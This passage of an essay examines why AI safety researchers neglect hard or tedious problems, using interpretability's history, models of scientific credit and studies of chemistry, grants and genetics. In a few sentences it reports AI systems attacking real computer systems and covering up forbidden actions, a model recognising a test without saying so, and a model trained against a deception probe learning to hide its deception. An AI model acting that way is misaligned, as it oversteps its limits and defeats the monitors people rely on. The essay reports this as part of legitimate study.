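One critic commenting on the essay noted that theorists often disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano, for example, once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. The critic argued that most people's views of the problem must therefore be wrong, and that a researcher who insists on working on what seems to be the hard part may spend years on something irrelevant. The critic guessed that this stubbornness had been as large a problem as researchers' preference for easier work. Another critic called theoretical work on agents "a castle in the clouds" and thought the community's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models.

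Leo Gao compared alignment with the history of language models. Many academics looked down on GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models grow. Skeptics said such systems learned only the surface of language. Gao argued that work can look shallow and still be a step toward the real goal, and that most work in any field is poor anyway. Wentworth replied that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work was poor, but it bothered him that the poor ideas were the ones that spread.

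Wentworth's account of recruitment seems to be out of date, or never to have been right. A commenter with figures from MATS wrote that only about 20% of the scholars in its last four or so programs had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked last among the six main sources of applicants the commenter listed. These figures undermine his explanation of why the scholars lack a physicist's command of mathematics, which he said was what he mainly meant, though they don't show that the scholars have it.

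The incentives he describes have better support, though most of it is anecdotal. A junior researcher wrote that nearly everyone at that stage has reason to "paper grind" for too long, and that short grants, which require visible progress, had delayed the writer's own decision to stop. Someone who self-described as a generalist not working on the problem reported meeting 100 to 200 AI safety people in two years and finding the vast majority working on comfortable, tractable things. When one reader doubted that anyone really flinches from the hard problems, another answered that five years earlier people had openly said the real problems were too difficult and "I must eat and have friends".

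Even a funder who agreed with Wentworth would struggle to tell good work on a hard problem from bad, because either may produce nothing legible for years. One commenter called this a large problem and had no solution to offer. Rewarding visible results may leave Alice without funding, but a funder who ignores results has little else to go on.

### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability, the study of how a network works internally, has had both prestige and a very ambitious goal. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering. This estimate doesn't show how many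 newcomers chose interpretability over other subjects, but at least one of Wentworth's readers had already argued that too large a share of junior researchers were choosing it.

Critics have good reason to suspect that interpretability became popular before its results justified it. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random settings and have learned nothing. A researcher who uses such a method gets a result to show funders whether or not there is anything to find.

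Some of the field's direction also rested on thin evidence. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. The example helped persuade much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Researchers then put great effort into sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to separate the concepts in the first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata says that he and Olah misread the circuit and that he knows of no second published example. Google DeepMind's team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them lower priority, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

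But Cammarata's work is also the best recent defense of the ambitious program. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata works for an interpretability company, Goodfire, and warns that the 90% depends on what one counts as a single job. Still, if the figures are roughly right, researchers may have turned away from seeking complete explanations just as the task was becoming easier.

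Interpretability also has practical uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool trained to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. There is also commercial demand for interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

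Interpretability was probably popular both because it mattered and because it was attractive science, and none of this evidence separates the two motives. The evidence does show that difficulty alone doesn't drive researchers away. Reverse-engineering a whole network is an extremely ambitious goal, yet many people took it up, presumably because explaining a single neuron or circuit is a satisfying result along the way. Alice's problem had no similar intermediate results.

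Wentworth largely exempted interpretability from his criticism. He told Gao that most of the work was poor but that the selection pressures didn't seem too bad. He thought the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as the world appeared to have. His complaint is therefore strongest for hard problems on which researchers see no sign of progress for years.

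### Two laboratories change course

Both DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved their interpretability teams away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team would work on problems directly relevant to the safe arrival of general AI and measure its progress by experiment. They advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and to design new ones only if those fail.

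A year later, on December 3, 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year it had turned toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating the networks' internal activity into text looked tractable.

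Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with which science is easier. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. The team has put a lot of effort into these investigations.

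Wentworth thought interpretability needed far more time than was available, so on his own premises abandoning the complete explanation isn't obviously a mistake, though someone who shares his worries could see it as another group of able people choosing problems that are easier to work on. He would presumably ask whether the new monitors will still work on much stronger models, and there is some reason to doubt it. At a workshop in July 2026, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI reported on training that penalizes a model whenever a probe of its internal activity detects deception. Increasing the penalty mostly taught the model to hide its deception, sometimes by changing the activity that the probe read, though at some settings training with the probe did produce honest work. Hiding from the probe is close to Carol's problem with tampered sensors, and a team that began with practical monitoring could end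 up facing that problem anyway.

People who hold the prestige view can point out that a gifted team prioritized attractive science for years and gave more attention to monitoring and investigation once incidents made them urgent. But an increased need for monitoring would explain the timing equally well. People who blame a lack of supervisors and posts may find it more telling that existing teams changed direction. When a lab's research leads can move people between problems, newcomers' preferences may matter less than either of the other views assumes.

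### How fashion can starve both ends

A survey could help settle which problems are neglected, but only if it asked separately about each problem's importance, the odds of progress and the number of people already working on it. Existing surveys don't settle the dispute. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists about priorities in AI reliability and security, and wrote that uncertainty about research directions was holding back progress. In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, asked the public and a panel of 14 alignment researchers, including the writer Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, about alignment disputes. A panel that small can reveal disagreements, but funders can't use it to work out which areas are short of people.

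The prestige view and Wentworth's view contradict each other only if ambitious work and admired work are the same. Suppose researchers most admire new results that fit inside a six-month grant. Running an old test on a new model wouldn't be new enough, and a theory of how to align a system without trustworthy sensors would take too long. Both would lose people to projects that are new enough and short enough, such as explaining one more circuit. Employers' current preference for Iterators also pushes people toward such projects.

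Some safety work may be short of people because it is both tedious and hard. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the July meeting, calls reliability "the underserved frontier". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said there that serious failures are so rare that even a year of testing reveals little, and that nobody knows how to improve reliability as predictably as extra computing power improves capabilities. Measuring how often a coding agent will delete a company's database is therefore both tedious and an unsolved research problem. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton reported that accuracy had risen steadily across recent models while reliability stayed almost flat. However, FAR.AI works on these problems, so it has an interest in calling them underserved, and progress could be slow because the problems are difficult as easily as because too few people work on them.

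The two shortages would need different remedies. Longer grants would let Alice continue but would do little for someone who maintains tests, and a promotion committee that gave credit for maintenance wouldn't help Alice. The two kinds of work compete directly only for people who could do either. One such person, a doctoral student in physics, asked in a comment on Wentworth's essay how to begin, and worried that applying to MATS would lead to "streetlight research". One reader recommended the program for its mentors and the chance to argue with other researchers. Another thought it would use up the student's motivation, and that $30,000 a year to think about alignment from scratch would be better.

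## How competition for credit distributes scientists: a worked model

A scientist deciding whether to work on a famous problem has to consider who else is working on it, because whoever solves it second gets little credit. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) model this decision as a mathematical game in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*. The scientists in the game want only credit. Each can either continue everyday research, which earns credit steadily, or compete to solve the big problem, where the first to succeed gets all the credit.

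If everyday research stands for testing and upkeep, the game shows when prestige would draw people away from them. But the famous problem has to be "hot", which Bergstrom and colleagues, in slides for a talk with the same title, describe as well defined, widely considered important and not a grind, because nobody knows in advance how to solve it. One of their examples is whether the Zika virus causes microcephaly, a birth defect.

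### Who enters the race

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Credit for the first person to solve the problem | 20 |
| h | One scientist's "scientific capital": ability, money, equipment and contacts | Alice 10, Bob 5, Carol 4 |
| H | Combined capital of everyone in the race | Depends on who enters |
| d | Difficulty of the problem | 5 |
| x | Opportunity cost: the credit everyday work would bring, per unit of capital and time | 1 |
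| F | Entry cost, such as learning the methods or equipping a laboratory | 4 |

An entrant with capital h solves the problem at an average rate of h/d per unit of time. It therefore takes d/H on average until somebody succeeds, and the chance that a particular entrant is first is h/H. The expected payoff from entering is

V·h/H − h·x·d/H − F

The first term is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. The second is the everyday credit a scientist gives up while the race lasts, and the third is the cost of getting started. Staying out of the race counts as zero.

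Alice, Bob and Carol study ancient languages, and someone has found a sequence of Stone Age symbols in an Australian cave. Alice is renowned, Bob is in mid-career and Carol has only just started. If Alice and Bob enter, H is 15 and the payoffs are:

Alice: 20 × 10/15 − 10 × 1 × 5/15 − 4 = 6
Bob: 20 × 5/15 − 5 × 1 × 5/15 − 4 = 1

Carol would raise H to 19 by joining them:

Carol: 20 × 4/19 − 4 × 1 × 5/19 − 4 ≈ −0.84

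So Carol stays out, and neither Alice nor Bob would gain by leaving. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In a second equilibrium, Alice and Carol race and Bob stays out, because he would lose about 0.05 by joining them. Bergstrom and colleagues consider the first more plausible because mistakes there would lead to larger losses. Bob would forgo 1 by wrongly leaving, while Carol would forgo only 0.29 by wrongly leaving the race with Alice. They prove that this reasoning always selects the scientists with the most capital. Still, Carol might keep Bob out if she could convince him early that she was committed.

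This agrees with part of the prestige view, since everyday work loses its strongest people first. Alice and Bob take 15 of the 19 units of capital with them, but they return when the problem is solved. The entrants' total loss of everyday credit is H·x·d/H, or x·d, which is 5 however many people enter, because a larger group finishes sooner. A single famous problem would therefore interrupt everyday work without leaving it short of people for long. A lasting shortage would require a steady supply of such problems, which AI research arguably has.

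### Changing the prize or the alternative

The payoff can also be written as (V − x·d)·h/H − F, where V − x·d is the prize minus the everyday work given up to win it. In the example this net prize is 15. Bergstrom and colleagues don't vary the numbers, but the formula gives the smallest net prize at which each person would enter, assuming that everyone with more capital has already entered. It is 4 for Alice, 12 for Bob and 19 for Carol.

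If the problem becomes more prestigious and V rises from 20 to 24, the net prize is 19 and Carol exactly breaks even. She enters only because the model assumes that indifferent scientists take part, so any smaller rise would leave her out. If V instead stays at 20 while everyday work becomes more rewarding, the net prize falls below 12 once x exceeds 1.6, and Bob goes back to his usual research. Alice does the same once x exceeds 3.2.

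An increase in the value of everyday work can therefore offset an increase in the prestige of the big problem. If V rose to 24, an x of 1.8 would restore the original outcome, with Carol at her everyday work. By the same logic, AI evaluators could keep their staff even if building models became more prestigious, provided the rewards for evaluation also grew enough.

With the prize still at 20 and x at 1, Bob drops out once the difficulty d exceeds 8, and Alice drops out once it exceeds 16. A harder problem therefore draws fewer people unless its prize also grows, which is close to Wentworth's complaint about the hardest parts of alignment.

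All this assumes that everyday work yields the same return per unit of capital for everyone. Bergstrom and colleagues show that the strongest scientists still race if their alternatives are better than other people's, as long as the advantage isn't too large. In the example, if Alice's everyday work were worth more than 2.8 per unit while Bob's and Carol's stayed at 1, Alice would keep to everyday work and only Bob and Carol would race.

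### Too many entrants or too few

Whether it matters that Bob left his usual work depends on what the solution is worth to society, and the scientists' payoffs don't include that. Bergstrom and colleagues suppose that a solved problem yields a benefit every year from then on. If B is that yearly benefit, r the rate at which society discounts the future and n the number of entrants, and if society bears the same costs as the scientists, then social welfare is

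(B/r − x·d) × H/(H + d·r) − n·F

The general result is that both too many and too few entrants are possible. The cave symbols can illustrate both, with time measured in years and an invented discount rate of 10%:

| Yearly benefit of a solution | Who enters for the credit | Who should enter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alice and Bob | Alice |
| 40 | Alice and Bob | Alice and Bob |
| 100 | Alice and Bob | Alice, Bob and Carol |

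Alice and Bob enter in every row because the prize is always 20. Alice alone would need six months on average. Bob's help cuts that to four, and Carol's would cut it to just over three. When the solution is worth 10 a year, saving two months doesn't justify Bob's entry cost, but he enters anyway because he has a one in three chance of the prize, much of it taken from Alice. When the solution is worth 100 a year, even the few weeks Carol would save justify her entry cost, but she stays out because she would lose by entering.

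So the number of researchers working on each problem doesn't show whether a prestigious problem has too many or an everyday one too few. That depends on how the credit for the work compares with its benefit to society. Bergstrom and colleagues expressly allow for research that brings scientists prestige but does little for society, and for valuable research that brings little prestige.

### A second stage that brings less credit

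Academic scientists can publish partial results, so they seldom have to solve a whole problem before they get recognition. In another example from the paper, a bacterium that lives in songbirds starts to infect ducks and geese. The first stage is to sequence its genome and find the mutations responsible, which earns 60. The second is to work out how the mutations act, which earns 30. Both stages have a difficulty of 15, and x is again 1. Daniela has a capital of 10 and Elton has 6.

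Entering the first stage costs only 1, and both do so. What Elton can expect from the second stage, if Daniela is in it too, is

30 × 6/16 − 6 × 1 × 15/16 − F = 5.625 − F

At an entry cost of 5, he gains 0.625 and stays. At 6, he would lose 0.375, so he leaves as soon as one of them has published the first stage. Daniela then finishes alone, and the second stage takes an average of 1.5 units of time instead of about 0.94.

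A new method for catching deception in language models might similarly attract several groups, of which only one stays to check it on other models. But in this model the weaker scientist leaves, because both face the same entry cost and Daniela has the better chance of earning it back. On these assumptions, poorly rewarded follow-up falls to the best-equipped laboratory rather than to whoever couldn't get into the race. This doesn't fit the complaint that the stars leave the checking to others, though the result could change if Daniela had a second famous problem waiting.

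Bergstrom and colleagues then suppose that nobody can publish the first stage separately. Elton would have to solve both stages to earn anything, and his chance at the combined prize would be good enough to keep him working until the end. In their model, social welfare is 51.03 with partial publication and 55.28 without it, and they conclude that sharing partial results can be bad for society.

These two welfare figures aren't comparable, however. Recalculating them shows that the first subtracts society's lost everyday work as it accrues within each stage, while the second subtracts all of it at the end, when it is discounted more heavily. If the loss is subtracted as it accrues in both cases, welfare without partial publication falls to about 45.5, which is lower than welfare with it. The finding about speed does hold, since the whole problem takes an average of 2.31 units of time without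 partial publication and 2.44 with it.

Partial credit can also bring people in. In an example from the talk slides, a federal team with a capital of 12 and a university team with a capital of 5 could investigate a mysterious disease in Louisiana. Both teams work on the cause if they can publish it before anyone has traced the source, but the university team never starts if they have to solve everything first. Giving credit for smaller pieces of work may therefore help weaker groups start, and also make it easier for them to stop.

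### When the desire for credit helps

Philosophers had already argued that self-interest might spread scientists across methods better than a pure love of truth would. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule with two methods, one more promising than the other. If each chemist chooses the more promising method and it fails, nobody will have been trying the other.

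Chemists who want a prize behave differently because each shares the chance of winning with everyone using the same method. Suppose there are 90 chemists, and the first method has a 60% chance of working and the second 30%. At most one can work, and a few people are enough to give either a fair trial. If everyone uses the first method, each chemist has a chance of 0.6/90, or about 0.7%. Someone who switched to the second would have a much better chance. Chemists keep switching until 60 use the first method and 30 the second, when each has a 1% chance. By then, the community's chance of success has risen from 60% to about 90%.

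Kitcher also found that this can fail. If the second method needs 20 people before it has its full chance of working, then by his formula someone who switches alone has only about a 0.2% chance of the prize, so nobody switches. His remedy was laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once. If 20 people switched together, each would have a 1.5% chance. The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction in much this way, because their leaders decided to.

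Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever is first. He argued that it allocates effort especially well where later successes add little benefit, as when society needs only one discovery of a molecule's structure. Evaluation often doesn't meet that condition. A second team that tests the same model and gets the same result adds something valuable, because it shows that others can rely on the first result. A rule that credits only the first team will leave such work undone, even if it distributes people well among discoveries.

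The arguments also require scientists to know a good deal about one another. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with equal prizes, each rewarded for what they added to their project's chance of success. When the scientists could all see what everyone else was doing, they divided well between the projects. When they could see only their near neighbors, most chose the easier project, and when they could see even less, none worked on the harder one. Each scientist overlooked most of the competition and so overestimated their own contribution. Strevens later examined how the rule can go wrong in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

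Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, showed that giving credit in proportion to importance generally doesn't produce the best distribution of researchers across projects. For example, two researchers might each choose between a celebrated proof worth 10 and a test suite worth 4, either of which they would certainly complete. If both work on the proof and split the credit, each gets 5, which is more than the test suite offers. The community then gets 10, when it could have had 14 if one of them had worked on the test suite.

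Two apparently unfair arrangements would fix this. The community could give 6 units of credit for the test suite, more than it is worth, and one researcher would move to it. Or it could give all the credit for the proof to the more famous researcher, and the other would move to the test suite for its ordinary 4 units. Kleinberg and Oren prove that both kinds of distortion can lead self-interested researchers to the best outcome. But Bergstrom and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that work, note that in some cases the credit system can't be adjusted enough to achieve it.

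The argument supports extra credit for whichever valuable project people would otherwise leave, not for evaluation in particular. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), the main finding is that communities may have to over-reward their key scientific challenges to get them solved. Someone like Wentworth could cite that in support of more prestige for theory.

How far the outcome falls below the best possible total depends on how researchers split the credit. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, restate Kleinberg and Oren's proof that researchers who divide it equally achieve at least half of that total. They add that two groups who publish nearly the same result rarely lose half their credit each. If groups kept full credit for duplicated results, crowding would have no limit, and the test suite in the example would need to earn more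 than 10 units of credit to attract anyone.

### If everyday work means evaluation

In Kitcher's account, a neglected method becomes attractive because few people compete for its prize. Evaluation may have no such correction. In the race for the cave symbols, x stays at 1 however many people have left, so the last tester at an institute earns no more credit per hour than when there were twenty. Losing the last tester might do far more damage than losing the first, but that damage wouldn't affect anyone's payoff.

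The model also omits salaries. In the model, only the winner collects V, while a real capability team pays its members whether or not they solve anything. Higher pay during the race works like a lower x. If joining the race paid an extra 0.8 per unit of capital and time, x would in effect fall from 1 to 0.2, and Carol would exactly break even, as she did when the prize rose to 24.

The model also has no employers. Anyone who can meet the entry cost may race, and everyday work always has room, so the model can't represent a field that turns away willing people because nobody has time to supervise them. Each scientist's capital is fixed. Carol can't raise hers to Bob's level by spending two years working with Alice, though Bergstrom and colleagues suggest letting capital grow as an extension. Kitcher mentioned that the difficulty of retraining might keep people from moving between fields, and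 Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses well-planned training for a similar reason.

The prize also doesn't always go to the person who earned it. Rubin and Schneider (2021) argue that when several people make the same discovery, members of marginalized groups can lose out on credit because of how scientific communities are connected, even without differences in skill or bias against them. A junior evaluator with few contacts might reasonably expect less than h/H of the prize and stay out of a race even when entering is the best choice under the formula.

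Finally, the scientists in the game don't care whether their work does any good. Many people who test AI systems do, and a tester who values preventing harm has, in effect, a higher x than from credit alone. With the original prize of 20, Bob stays at his everyday work if that concern is worth more than 0.6 to him per unit of capital and time. We can't tell from the model how common such people are, or whether they would still choose testing if they believed the famous problem would prevent more harm.

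## What studies of scientists' problem choices have found

Scientists may choose a problem because it interests them, because a grant pays for it or because they have always worked on it, though models are simpler if they assume scientists want only credit. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews evidence from economics and sociology, large publication datasets, surveys and interviews. A recurring question is whether scientists broadly pick the topics that bring the largest rewards, or mostly follow their social surroundings, their identities and the path they are already on. According to the review, researchers still know too little about what it takes to enter a new topic and why certain topics bring rewards, and scientists' reported motives differ from their behavior.

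That mismatch makes surveys hard to rely on, since few people would tell a stranger that they chose a problem to impress their colleagues. Publication and grant records avoid this difficulty, but much of the best data comes from biomedicine. These records can help test two parts of the claim, that researchers favor problems that bring recognition and that important work goes undone as a result. They don't cover mission framing or whether safety work brings less recognition than capability work.

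Studies of topic choice within AI seem to be scarce. One exception is *Optimists at Heart* (2022), a survey of researchers who work on AI for games. It uses a scheme from the sociology of science that divides motives into gold (money), ribbons (prestige) and puzzles (curiosity). Before seeing these categories, participants explained in their own words why they had written a recent paper. About half mentioned personal interest, and some were working on games they had played for decades. This is weak evidence against the idea that recognition drives topic choice. But people who study games may be unusually ready to follow their interests, and someone who mentions curiosity may also care about prestige.

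Many researchers may hardly choose their topics at all. A scientist turned journalist argued in 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don’t Choose Their Specialty* (2026) that people looking for postdoctoral jobs apply wherever they are qualified and might have useful contacts, with interest in the topic "at best a distant third". Doctoral students in the European Union face something similar, because each project is its own funded position. This is one person's impression, but it probably applies quite well to newcomers in AI safety, who apply to several fellowships at once and work on whatever the mentor who accepts them is doing. If so, the number of newcomers who work on testing depends more on how many positions there are than on how much they admire the work.

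### Career pressure favors safe work

The largest of these studies covers biomedical chemistry. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, which a journal published in 2015, turned about 6.5 million abstracts into a network. Each chemical is a point, and a line joins two chemicals once an article has dealt with both. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links. Chemicals that often appear together form clusters, which roughly match subfields. A paper can add to the network in five ways:

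| Strategy | What the paper does |
|---|---|
| Jump | Introduces a chemical that is new to the network |
| New consolidation | Links two known chemicals in the same cluster for the first time |
| New bridge | Links two known chemicals in different clusters for the first time |
| Repeat consolidation | Returns to a known link within a cluster |
| Repeat bridge | Returns to a known link between clusters |

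Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in published papers repeated known ones. Another 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of possible new links per known link grew from 22 to 188. Most of those possible links are surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were still missing opportunities and focusing increasingly on established knowledge.

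Riskier papers did get more attention when they succeeded. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who cares only about citations should therefore take the risk if the chance of success, as a fraction of the chance with a known link, is at least

new link: 8.38/11.00 ≈ 0.76
new chemical: 8.38/12.90 ≈ 0.65

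If 80% of projects on known links lead to a paper, for example, a project on a new link needs a 61% chance of success to match their average citations, and one on a new chemical needs 52%. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk. They had to judge this rather than measure it, because failed projects leave no paper to count. In this example, if 60% of projects on new chemicals succeeded, the risk would be worth taking for the citations alone. The missing failures also mean that scientists attempt risky work more often than its share of published papers suggests.

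The highest honors tend to go to scientists who take more risks. Foster and colleagues looked at 241,176 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry, and found that the winners introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did. They suggest that the hope of winning such a prize is the most plausible reason scientists take as many risks as they do.

The desire for recognition can therefore encourage either safe or risky work. A chemist who needs a permanent job has reason to publish mostly on familiar links, while one who already has a job and wants a Nobel Prize has reason to take occasional risks. The study supports the idea that rewards shape which problems researchers choose, but for most researchers most of the time, those rewards favor safe work over ambitious work. This finding is closer to Wentworth's complaint about alignment research than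 to the complaint that everyone is chasing grand problems.

Safe work isn't necessarily unglamorous, however. A paper that returns to a known link may report a new experiment on a fashionable drug, which looks the same in the network as a careful check of somebody else's result. Checking can also be a safe career move if it reliably leads to publications. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, give the example of Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of many studies of the same medical treatment and which researchers can be confident of finishing and publishing. An evaluator who reruns an old test on a new model can be just as confident of getting a result, but is much less likely to get a publication from it.

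These incentives seem likely to apply to doctoral students and research fellows in AI, who need papers to get their next post. They apply less to salaried researchers at a frontier lab, who can keep their jobs after a failed project and whose employer values much work that never appears in a journal. They may be freer to take risks than chemists are, or they may face pressure from product schedules that would not show up in a study of chemists.

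### Funders reward novelty but penalize risk

More recently, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined whether 103,164 grant cycles that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2015 were renewed. All the grants were of the standard type that American biomedical laboratories depend on, and 45.2% were renewed for another cycle. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, adjusting for the investigator's age, record and funding, among other things.

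| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | −9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Later work cites a paper but ignores the earlier work it drew on | −11.1 |
| Pivoting | The investigator combines subjects in ways absent from their own recent papers | −6.9 |
| Standing out | The investigator combines subjects in ways that others with grants in the same area don't | −4.0 |

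Novel grants, whose papers combined subjects that nobody had combined until recently, were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky grants were less likely to be. Reviewers apparently like new ideas but dislike uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. If funders of AI safety have the same tastes, they add to the pressure on researchers to choose new but manageable projects, which could leave both routine testing and the hardest theory short of people.

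The differences are associations, and risk itself may not cause them. Some grants look risky on the first measure because they produced a paper that hardly anyone cited, and a reviewer might reasonably hold that against them. Adjusting for the number and quality of publications reduced some of the differences but didn't remove them. Someone who has moved to another subject may also not want to renew the old grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most investigators do apply, partly because in 2015 the renewal rate in their sample (35.9%) was close to the success rate among applications for renewal (34.5%).

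Some evidence suggests that the penalty for risky research is larger than it should be. On most of the measures, it was larger for novel research and for investigators with their first grant, where reviewers have the least reason to be confident that a risky project will fail. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones were generally cited more in patents, which suggests that reviewers had held them to a higher standard.

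Funding constraints apparently keep many scientists from the research they would choose. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a program that makes quick funding decisions, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies didn't constrain them. The changes they had in mind included more ambitious programs. If researchers prefer ambitious work but do conservative work, their preference can't by itself explain what a field neglects, because funders also have to share that preference.

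These percentages don't apply to researchers at frontier labs, who have no grants to renew. They are more relevant to independent researchers and small nonprofits that depend on a series of short grants. Even for them, the comparison is loose, because a handful of AI safety funders who know the applicants may judge risk quite differently from a panel of biologists.

Staying on one topic can also be risky. Franzoni and Stephan describe the immunologist James Allison, who persisted with one approach to treating cancer while clinicians doubted it and drug companies weren't interested. The resulting drug was approved in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Someone who works on an unfashionable alignment problem for a decade takes a similar risk, but would count as cautious in a study that measures risk-taking by changes of topic.

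### Why important genes go unstudied

Genetics has the clearest evidence that important work can go undone for decades. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on human protein-coding genes. The 16% of these genes that scientists had reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, while 27% of the genes had never been studied in a full publication.

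Stoeger and colleagues then tried to predict the number of papers on each gene from its physical, chemical and biological properties alone. With 430 properties, the predicted ranking of genes had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Using only 15 properties lowered this to 0.61. Most of the 15 made a gene easy or hard to study with older methods. They include how much of the gene's product cells make, how long the gene is and how well people tolerate mutations in it. When the prediction also used the number of papers on related genes in animals and other organisms, the correlation rose to 0.87.

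The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show certain signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in large genetic surveys, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least studied genes. Funding followed the same pattern. A model based mainly on properties of the genes predicted NIH spending with a correlation of 0.70, and adding everything known about the genes' links to disease raised this only to 0.73.

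Stoeger and colleagues found that data useful for planning experiments already existed for 83% of the unstudied genes. This partly answers the objection that attention shouldn't be proportional to importance, because a scientist may learn more from the tenth study of a gene for which good tools exist than from the first study of one that nobody can detect. A gene called C1orf106, for example, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and turned up often in large experiments, but nobody followed it up for years.

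The uneven study of genes is good evidence that valuable work can go undone, but much weaker evidence that prestige is the reason. Scientists began with the genes that were easy to study, and later scientists built on their knowledge and materials. Stoeger and colleagues do mention that studying unfamiliar genes poses a career risk to junior researchers. Even under grants meant for exploratory or innovative research, work was concentrated on few genes, with 5% of the genes accounting for half of the publications.

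Later work has looked for the point at which researchers drop the neglected genes. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, these genes often appear among the significant results of experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. Scientists drop them when they summarize the results and write the paper, and subsequent studies don't pick them up again. The initial experiments have therefore been done, but researchers who saw the results decided to write about more familiar genes, perhaps because readers and reviewers will more easily see the point of studying them.

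The COVID-19 emergency didn't quickly change scientists' habit of studying familiar genes. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that scientists still didn't study genes that had received little attention before the pandemic, even when large experiments had flagged them as relevant to the disease. The analysis dates from early in the pandemic, when nobody could yet tell how important each gene was. But researchers had strong reasons to care about the outcome, and a useful discovery would have brought them great recognition.

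AI evaluation could easily develop similar habits. A test that a computer can score is easier to write and run than one that needs experts to read every answer, and people keep using a benchmark once it exists, as they did with ImageNet. Dangerous behavior that is hard to measure might then get little attention, even from people who think it matters. The comparison with genetics is imperfect because genes stay the same for decades, while a new model can make an old test useless within a year. A lab can also assign its staff to study a neglected risk, whereas no one has that authority over the world's geneticists.

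### Rushed work on promising proteins

Scientists' choice of which genes to study shows inertia more than ambition. Historical work at Linköping University fits better with the idea that scientists pursue prestige. It followed 22 areas of the life sciences in Germany, Britain and the United States from 1750 into the twentieth century, using records of funding, research and personal networks. Scientists and officials both treated success in the academic job market as the main sign that an area had a future. Attention, money and prestige went to the areas where competition for jobs was already most intense.

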